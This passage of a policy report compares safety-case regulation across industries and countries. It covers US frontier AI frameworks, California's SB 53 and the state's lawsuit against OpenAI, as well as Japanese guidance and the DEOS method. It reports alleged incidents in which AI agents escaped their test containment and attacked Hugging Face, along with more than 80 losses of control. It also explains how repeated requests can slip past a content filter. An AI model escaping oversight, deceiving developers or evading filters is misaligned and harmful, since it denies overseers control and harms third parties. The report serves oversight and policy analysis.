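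The California Environmental Protection Agency's parallel amendments took effect on 1 July 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval*, 2026), but the workplace safety board rejected the looser version of its own rule (Gruenberg, *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, 2026). Lawmakers had meanwhile advanced a bill to write the existing worker protections into state law (CalMatters, *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*, 2026).

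### Infusion pumps

Some American agencies and companies already use arguments much like safety cases. The CSB cites NASA and the NRC as examples, and a Shell representative told the CSB that the company had used safety cases worldwide since 2002. The clearest example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

Makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients, usually get permission to sell a new model by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This comparison does little to catch a fault that both pumps share. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of pump problems, some of them fatal, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Some pumps' software registered one key press as several, so a nurse who entered 5 might get 55.

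In 2010 the FDA therefore proposed that makers submit an assurance case, and kept the recommendation in its final 2014 guidance. For the keypad, a maker could claim that a single press will not cause an overdose. It might support this with tests of worn keys and a check that makes the nurse confirm unusually high doses. A reviewer could ask whether busy nurses press "confirm" without looking. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may present its evidence another way, but it cannot sell the pump until the FDA is satisfied.

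## How American companies and states argue that frontier AI is safe

No federal statute lets an agency keep a frontier AI model off the market the way the FDA can with a new drug. Developers decide when a model is safe enough, usually under a safety framework they wrote and published themselves. Three states now have laws built around these frameworks, and California is suing OpenAI.

### How a safety framework works

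Suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its safety framework sets a capability threshold for this risk, such as giving a person with a basic biology degree "substantial" help in producing a known pathogen. The company then needs a test for "substantial". In a hypothetical trial, volunteers plan the laboratory work on paper. Those without the model get 20 of 100 steps right, and those with it get 45. If the company has defined substantial help as at least doubling the score, its model has crossed the threshold.

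A company whose model crosses a threshold can normally still release it, but must first add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Suppose testers find that the filter catches 99 of every 100 such requests. A user who tries 100 versions of a request then has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if the attempts are independent). Closing an account after five blocked requests cuts the chance to about 5 percent per account, but users may open new accounts.

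Senior managers then decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a report, often called a system card, on its tests and safeguards. Outsiders can read in the report that the filter catches 99 percent of dangerous requests, but they usually cannot rerun the test. The company also chose what "substantial" means and the 5 percent it was willing to accept.

### What three companies promise

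Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. The table compares later versions.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that evade control |
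| Main document | Risk report every three to six months | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety case review |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone | OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but must say so publicly | Google DeepMind warns that its safeguards work fully only if others adopt similar ones |

Google DeepMind comes closest to promising a safety case. Before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds, it reviews a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The 2025 version of its framework extends this to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI sends its two reports to an internal advisory group, which makes a recommendation to management. The reports contain much of the evidence a safety case would need, but not necessarily an argument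 connecting it.

Anthropic used to promise that, once its models could automate enough AI research, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Its newer risk reports are closer to the alternative to safety cases that Greenblatt proposed, although they must also assess the overall level of risk.

The February revision also dropped Anthropic's better-known promise to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The company now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argues that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead.

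That reasoning may well be right, but it is now an argument that the world would be no safer without the model, rather than that the model is safe. Older industries faced the same competitive pressure, and binding codes relieved much of it. After Massachusetts adopted its boiler code, a careful boiler maker in the state no longer had to fear a local rival who saved money on steel. No American code gives AI developers similar protection.

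### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The law requires a large developer to first publish a framework covering, among other things, how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft, uses outside evaluators and handles risks from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model itself, or a model escaping its developer's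 control. The law does not specify which thresholds or safeguards are good enough.

The developer must then follow its framework. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and it may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers regularly send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

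*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The American rule on air receivers still names a code from 1968. SB 53 avoids this problem because a developer can update its framework whenever it learns something.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that extra safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The watchdog disputed this reading of the framework. OpenAI answered that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests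 and that its internal experts agreed, but it had also said that it had no definitive way to assess this ability.

A court settling such a dispute would have to interpret OpenAI's own wording and then decide whether a model has an ability that OpenAI cannot measure properly. NHTSA, by contrast, can measure a car's stopping distance. SB 53 requires each company to write the standard it certifies itself against, so a company that wants fewer disputes can write a vaguer standard.

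The reporting duty has a different gap. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a duty to report that attack would depend on the fourth definition, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone.

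### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then brought most of its wording into line with SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The reports will go to a new AI office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for fires and earthquakes. The choice of agency could matter more than the shorter deadline, because bank examiners are used to reading confidential records and disagreeing with the firms that keep them.

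The Illinois law, like the other two, consists mainly of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI. A company that sells its models nationally can therefore reuse much of its paperwork, but it will also repeat any mistake in its framework in all three states, because each law starts from the company's own document.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws on its first page, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Penalties for unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation, but California courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million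 in penalties on that basis against Johnson & Johnson, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

The state mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could break into computer networks, removed their safeguards for testing, and then ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

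OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. In its complaint, the state also calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

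American courts have heard the first of these arguments before. In 1932, the owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm argued that most tugs did not carry the radios that would have warned them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case concerned negligence at sea, but the same reasoning may apply to public nuisance, which requires an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. If every lab has trouble containing its agents, this may be a reason for all of them to build better test environments.

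OpenAI could make a stronger argument about the safeguards. A model trained to refuse hacking requests will fail a hacking test even if it has the skill, so testers sometimes have to remove its refusals to see what it can do. But then only the test environment contains the agents, so OpenAI would still have to answer the state's complaint about that environment. The figure of 80 incidents is harder to use because the complaint's opening pages don't include the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control in a thousand tests would be dreadful, but 80 in ten million might mean that containment nearly always worked.

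California is asking for penalties and for an order that would make OpenAI remove the danger. A judge who grants the order may have to decide how strong a test environment must be, and there is no AI equivalent of the ASME code to consult. The order would bind only OpenAI. Other labs might copy the precautions to avoid being sued, much as carmakers could learn from the Pinto verdict, but they would be guessing at what another court might require.

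Other states may answer differently. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep its records on the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" as the reason.

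### What outside checks would need

So far, the American approach to AI looks much like self-certification for cars, backed by lawsuits. One difference is that the car-safety regulator, NHTSA, has an agreed test and can run it on any car it buys.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. It defends SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better rules later.

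California's system for checking companies is unfinished. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to build up the organisations that evaluate models and assess companies, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California still has to settle basic questions, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports to prioritise. Deciding which companies to cover will get harder as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model could then fall below a limit based on computing power.

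The report also shows how few people know this subject well. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. All three finished their work on the report before moving, but a state that wants independent examiners will recruit from the same small group as the companies.

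*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, describes what such examiners could do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute to promote AI auditing, wrote it with a large group of co-authors. They want outsiders with secure access to confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and to assess the companies' practices against relevant standards. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some details have to stay secret and many need an expert to interpret them.

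The proposal defines four assurance levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still have to trust the company on many points. At the fourth, they verify continuously, using methods meant to catch a company that is deceiving them. The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean almost anything. Even with a low-level audit, the public would know how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word.

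Auditors can already do the first half of this job. They could check whether a company closes accounts after five blocked requests, or whether it ran a test as described. An auditor with access to the logs might also have found OpenAI's alleged failure to notice its escaped agents. The second half depends on standards that mostly do not exist. Without them, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its framework but has no agreed basis for calling the framework inadequate. A clean audit could then mislead people, as TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system did.

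In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argued that the most important requirements in one federal proposal, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that nobody had developed and certified assessors who did not exist. The Institute thought that putting these in place would take years. But the White House has given frontier developers only until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

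### Washington's voluntary rules and the fight over state laws

Federal AI policy has relied mainly on voluntary standards and agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to share. The June 2026 executive order added a voluntary review framework. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), officials finished the framework in August but had still not published it in September. Outsiders could therefore learn little from a company's promise to follow it.

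"Voluntary" may also be the wrong word for what happens in practice. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. This informal power can stop a dangerous model quickly, but developers cannot prepare a safety argument in advance unless officials explain what would satisfy them.

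Congress has argued about whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden these laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

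In September, Senate negotiators considered a more ambitious bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but would have let the federal government block unsafe models. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the senators also considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This seems close to the British approach. A coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen replied in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calling for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits and opposing any trade of strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

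Anthropic has its own draft bill, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

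California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks that a company must plan for, but Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act. To suspend a model after something like the Hugging Face attack, the department would have to convince a judge that a far worse incident was imminent, not just foreseeable. Other laws would still apply below the threshold, so critics are a little unfair when they accuse Anthropic of letting companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because the best time to stop a model that could help design a pathogen is well before anyone starts designing one.

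| Proposal | Safety standard | Checker | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Threshold of harm for court action | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | A federal judge | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent verifiers | The government | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verifiers | The government | Keeps stronger ones |
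| SAFE AI Act | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Keeps stronger ones |

The last three were the main bills before Congress in early December. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which they think is far too long.

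The bills could also close some of the gaps in SB 53. Three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, whereas most of the triggers on California's list do. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to "acceptable levels". The bill contains no binding standard, so each verifier would have to decide what is acceptable.

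An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments tied to the result, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the company's business next year. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, counted from the end of its assessment rather than from when it noticed the risk. ARI (2026) separately proposes starting with government examiners and adding accredited private ones only when the market for them can resist capture. Boeing's experience with the FAA supports that order, although the government would then have to compete with AI companies for staff.

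An unsigned proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would supply both the examiners and the missing code. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Under the proposal, federal agencies and national laboratories would do the same for AI within six months, with levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check that the safeguards match each model's level. The proposal argues that without common standards, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts are less certain about who is liable, which fits the California case well.

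Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which an inspector can measure directly. A model's abilities have to be inferred from tests, and they can grow when the model is given better tools. Six months is also very short. ASME took about four years to produce its first boiler code, even though engineers already knew a great deal about why boilers burst.

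The proposal would test its hazard levels against real incidents. OpenAI's 80 losses of control might show which agent abilities and test environment faults make escape possible. California alleges that OpenAI will not describe those incidents in detail, so a court order to hand over the records may be the first useful step towards an American code.

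## Japan: official guidance, agreed practice and AI

Japanese ministries often ask companies to make changes rather than ordering them to, and most comply even when no law requires it. The government took the same approach to AI until November 2026, when it began planning penalties after some companies refused to cooperate with an official inquiry.

### How administrative guidance works

Japanese law calls such a request administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*). The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, defines this as guidance, recommendations, advice or similar acts by which a public body asks particular people to do something without issuing a binding order.

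Suppose several electric scooters catch fire while charging. The ministry calls in the manufacturers' association, and engineers from the member companies compare the fires and agree to fit a chip that stops charging at 45°C. The ministry then tells the association that it expects every member to do this. A manufacturer that ignores the request has broken no law, but newspapers may name it, and it will deal with the same officials the next time it wants a permit or a subsidy. The ministry can also propose a binding rule if too many companies refuse.

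This can be fast. The American workplace agency took seven years to lower its benzene limit after losing in court, while the scooter chip could be in shops within months. But outsiders may never learn why the engineers chose 45°C instead of 40°C, and the companies that would have paid for the stricter limit helped make the choice. An importer outside the association may not hear about the chip.

Officials have also used their other powers to make "voluntary" requests hard to refuse. Tokyo held back permission for a block of flats while it pressed the developer to negotiate with the neighbours. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officials could not keep withholding permission once the developer had clearly refused to cooperate. In the suburb of Musashino, the mayor was convicted for denying water to a developer who had not followed the city's guidance.

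The 1993 Act turned such limits into general rules. Officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat anyone worse for refusing. They may not threaten to use a permit power that they cannot or do not intend to use. They must state the purpose of their guidance and who is responsible for it, and normally put it in writing if asked. When they give the same guidance to many companies, they normally have to publish it.

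These rules work best against open threats. A manufacturer that lost a subsidy a year after rejecting advice would struggle to prove that the two were connected, so manufacturers still have a reason to comply.

### Quality control and zero accidents

Japanese factories developed their own ways of agreeing on good practice. In 1950 the American statistician W. Edwards Deming taught Japanese engineers and managers to control quality with statistics. For example, if a machine cuts pins to 10.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, about 99.7 percent of the pins should be between 9.94 and 10.06 mm. A pin of 10.08 mm is therefore a reason to look for a fault, even if the customer would accept it. From 1962, small groups of workers called quality circles met to find the causes of defects and suggest improvements. The Japanese word for this steady improvement is *kaizen*.

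The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association, an employers' body, applied a similar idea to accidents in the zero-accident campaign it began in 1973. Before a job, a team looks at a picture of the work, lists what could go wrong, picks the most serious danger and agrees on what to do about it. Many workers also point at what they are checking and call out its state. For example, a worker about to open a pump would point at the switch and call, "Switch off, padlock on!" In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, pointing and calling reduced mistakes in a simple task from 2.38 to 0.38 per 100 actions.

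Deaths at work in Japan roughly halved in the ten years after 1972. The campaign may have helped, but a new workplace safety law came into force in 1972 and the economy slowed sharply soon afterwards, so the figures cannot show how much.

A target of zero also differs from the tests in other countries, such as Britain, where inspectors can accept that a machine is safe enough even though it may one day hurt someone. Under the zero-accident campaign, no injury is acceptable. This encourages people to keep looking for dangers but gives them no way to decide when a machine is ready for use. The target can also tempt managers to hide injuries. A good record on small injuries is weak evidence about rare disasters, as the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed.

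The method depends heavily on alert workers, whereas European machine standards put safe design and guards before warnings and training. Japan has moved closer to the European approach. Since 2006, the law has required employers in many industries to try to assess and reduce risks.

### Safety and peace of mind

Japanese officials often promise both *anzen* and *anshin*. *Anzen* means safety, which an engineer can support with evidence. *Anshin* means peace of mind, which depends on whether people trust those responsible.

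Japan's testing for mad cow disease shows how the two can differ. After the country found its first case in 2001, the government had every slaughtered cow tested. The test could hardly ever detect the disease in young animals, so testing them added little to *anzen*, and in 2005 the government dropped the requirement for cattle up to 20 months old. Local authorities still tested all cattle until 2013 because they feared shoppers would lose confidence.

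A government can reasonably care about *anshin*, since people who distrust safe food or medicine may suffer harm. But officials may protect it by keeping quiet about risks. Anyone who proposes a new safeguard has to admit that the old ones left some risk.

### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear power companies and officials assured people living near reactors that a severe accident could not happen, a belief the Japanese now call the safety myth (*anzen shinwa*). In 1992 the industry ministry asked the companies to prepare for severe accidents, but only through administrative guidance.

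On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. A tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The operator, TEPCO, had designed the plant's defences for one of about 6 metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that waves could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research instead of building higher defences.

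NAIIC, which investigated the accident, was the first independent commission that Japan's parliament had ever set up. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants nine times, according to NEI Magazine's *A manmade accident*. They found that TEPCO's relationship with its regulator, NISA, amounted to "regulatory capture". Banks's *The Fukushima accident* quotes their conclusion that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", and that it resulted from "collusion" between the government, regulators and the operator.

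This affected safety arguments. In one episode the commission described, regulators told the power companies that they need not consider a long loss of all electricity, then asked them to write a report explaining why. The regulators had set the conclusion before the argument was written, whereas the Nimrod's consultants had only assumed theirs.

The chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further in his foreword to the English edition. He called the disaster "made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience, reluctance to question authority and loyalty to the group. The Japanese edition did not contain this passage. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, objected that if culture explains what TEPCO's managers did, no individual has to answer for it.

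Curtis has the better argument. Another Japanese company ran the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake's centre and shut down safely. Its planners had insisted on a site almost 15 metres above the sea. Luck helped too, because the earthquake lowered the ground by a metre and the water stopped just short of the main site. National culture cannot explain why one Japanese company built high enough and another did not.

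The commission's findings about the regulator also have close foreign parallels. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the offshore regulators before Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon had similar conflicts of interest. Kurokawa's list may help explain why so few people inside the Japanese system objected, but making one body responsible for both promoting and inspecting an industry seems to cause problems in any country.

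In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission. Rules that took effect in July 2013 made measures against severe accidents compulsory and tightened protection against earthquakes and tsunamis. They applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, and no reactor could restart until the authority had found that it met them.

The authority has used these powers. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because the operator, which carried the burden of proof, could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

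### An argument that keeps changing

Meanwhile, some Japanese computer scientists had been working on a different problem. A safety argument describes a system as it is when the argument is written, but software, its users and the other systems it relies on keep changing.

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) began funding a research project called DEOS in 2006. JST's *DEOS Project Glossary* expands the initials as both "Dependable Embedded Operating System" and the more ambitious "Dependability Engineering for Open Systems". The Open Group's *Real-Time & Embedded Systems Forum* (2012) explains that DEOS, unlike most methods, assumes that developers cannot determine everything about a system in advance and must therefore design it to cope well with failures.

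JST's *Concept of DEOS* describes two linked cycles. In one, people adapt the system when its purpose or surroundings change. In the other, they respond immediately to a failure and then repair the cause. The project calls the combined process a way of achieving *kaizen*, a term used in factories.

The argument that accompanies the system through both cycles is called a D-Case, where D stands for dependability. JST's *D-Case Editor* describes it as an extension of the assurance case. A D-Case looks much like a British diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, but some of its evidence can come from the running system, and an author can link it to a D-Case that another organisation maintains.

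Take an invented care home where sensors detect when a resident falls. The home's manager, the nurses and the software company agree on this D-Case:

| Part of the D-Case | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | A nurse gets an alarm within 30 seconds of a fall |
| Context | 60 rooms, with two nurses on duty at night |
| Strategy | Limit each source of delay separately |
| Evidence | In tests, the sensor took at most 10 seconds to recognise a fall |
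| Monitor | The server must pass on each alarm within 10 seconds; the system measures this continuously |
| External link | The pager company's own D-Case supports a limit of 5 seconds |

The three delays add up to at most 25 seconds, which leaves a margin of 5 seconds. The home then opens 40 more rooms, and the server starts taking up to 12 seconds. The total can now reach 27 seconds, so the goal still holds, but the server has exceeded its agreed limit. The failure cycle begins before anyone has waited too long for help. The system sends alarms straight to a bell in the nurses' room, and an engineer finds that the server is overloaded.

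The other cycle then deals with the change itself. The context still gives 60 rooms, so part of the argument no longer matches the building. The manager, nurses and company could buy a faster server, or accept a limit of 12 seconds and a smaller margin. They record their decision and their reasons in a database, so that after an accident the home can show who agreed to what, and when. This accountability was one of the project's main aims.

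A monitor only covers what someone has thought to measure. If a sensor misses a fall, no alarm goes out and the server's delay looks normal. To find missed falls, the nurses would have to record the falls they discover themselves and compare them with the alarms. Agreement has limits too, because the scooter makers could all agree on 45°C and be wrong. The people in the care home could just as easily agree on a bad D-Case, so an outsider still needs to challenge it.

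Even so, the method addresses a weakness that British investigators found in both the Nimrod and North Sea platforms, where the written argument no longer matched the ageing equipment. A D-Case linked to a count of fuel leaks or overdue repairs would have made this mismatch harder to miss, provided that someone had to respond when the count rose.

The work led to an international standard, IEC 62853, *Open systems dependability* (2018), which helps organisations decide what they must do throughout a system's life to keep it dependable and to assure others that they are succeeding. It is organised around four tasks: reaching agreement, being accountable, responding to failures and adapting to change. British specialists also took an interest. *Assurance of open systems dependability*, by Bloomfield, Butler and Netkachova, combines the DEOS model with the British claims-arguments-evidence method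 to develop principles for the safety and security of road transport.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan first regulated AI through guidance and tried to keep legislation to a minimum. In December 2024 a government panel concluded that legal rules should cover only matters where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024).

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act the following May. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* gives the Act's aim as making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), contains few duties for companies. Companies must cooperate with government measures, though they face no penalty for refusing, and are to try to use AI actively. The government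 must draw up a basic plan, issue guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on what it learns.

Companies also helped to shape the policy. *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (内閣府, 2025), the minutes of the first meeting of the Cabinet Office's AI expert panel, lists 16 members who attended. Seven worked for companies, including Sony, NEC and the Tokyo developer Sakana AI. The others were mostly academics and lawyers, and one was the head of the Japan AI Safety Institute. Nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although a plan for the riskiest models depends on how those companies behave.

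The government adopted its first basic plan on AI in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the government was worried about cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The draft proposed closer cooperation with AI developers and foreign governments.

This speed left little time for comment. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that it had less than a week. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires at least 30 days for binding orders. As the federation acknowledged, the basic plan is not such an order, so the government could choose a shorter period.

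Guidance also covers particular problems, such as the disclosure of training data. In August 2026 the government urged AI companies, including foreign ones operating in Japan, to disclose information about the data their models learn from (The Japan Times, *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data*, 2026). The draft principles were explicitly not binding, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. An author who suspects a company of training its model on stolen books can therefore cite the principles, but cannot rely on them alone to make the company answer.

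### What the guidelines ask companies to show

A Japanese company that wants to build a safe AI product can choose from several sets of guidelines. The broadest are the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in 2024. They set out ten principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and explain how developers, providers and business users should each apply them. Experts have been revising the section on risks since August 2026. They had met three times by the end of October, but the officials' papers for all three meetings had not been made public, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Companies will be able to read the new list of risks, but may not learn which risks the officials considered and left out.

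The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, has written more practical guides. One lists ten things to examine in a system based on a large language model, such as harmful answers, privacy, security and robustness, and suggests questions and tests for each. A second guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It describes the steps a company can follow, from planning the attacks to fixing the weaknesses they reveal.

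The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) published a guideline on the quality of machine learning in 2020, and later one on generative AI. A company could apply its approach to an AI camera that stops a metal press when a hand comes too close. The company first assesses how badly someone could be injured if the camera misses a hand, which determines how strict the later checks must be. It then lists the conditions in which the camera will be used. Bright or dim light, bare or gloved hands, and slow or fast movement give eight combinations. If only 12 of 10,000 training pictures show a gloved hand moving fast in dim light, the company knows to collect more of those. After testing the trained model, it must keep checking that the camera works well in the factory.

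QA4AI, a group of engineers and researchers from companies and universities, produced another guideline in 2019. It asks teams to judge a product on its data, its model, the whole system, the development process and, unusually, what customers expect. If buyers expect a camera never to miss a hand, the other four have to be much better than if buyers see the camera as a backup to a metal guard. The company can improve the camera or explain its limits more clearly. The guideline therefore asks engineers to consider *anshin*, and treats too much *anshin* as a problem.

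None of these guidelines requires a D-Case, and the AI Promotion Act does not require any kind of structured argument. A company can work through the lists, run the tests and file the results without writing down why they show that the product is safe enough. AIST's guideline comes closest to such an argument, because it leads from a possible injury to the required quality, then to the data and tests. But a reader still has to work out why eight combinations are enough, or whether someone forgot to include wet hands.

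This looks like a missed opportunity, because changing circumstances are one of the main difficulties in arguing that an AI model is safe. In the British cyberattack template, for example, a customer's new tool can raise the model's test score and so invalidate the developer's argument. A D-Case would be well suited to recording that score, along with a limit that triggers a review. It would not settle the harder question of whether the test measures real hacking ability.

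### Penalties for refusing to answer

Guidance works best when a company needs the ministry's goodwill. An American developer that sells access to its model over the internet may need no Japanese permit or subsidy, so officials have less to bargain with.

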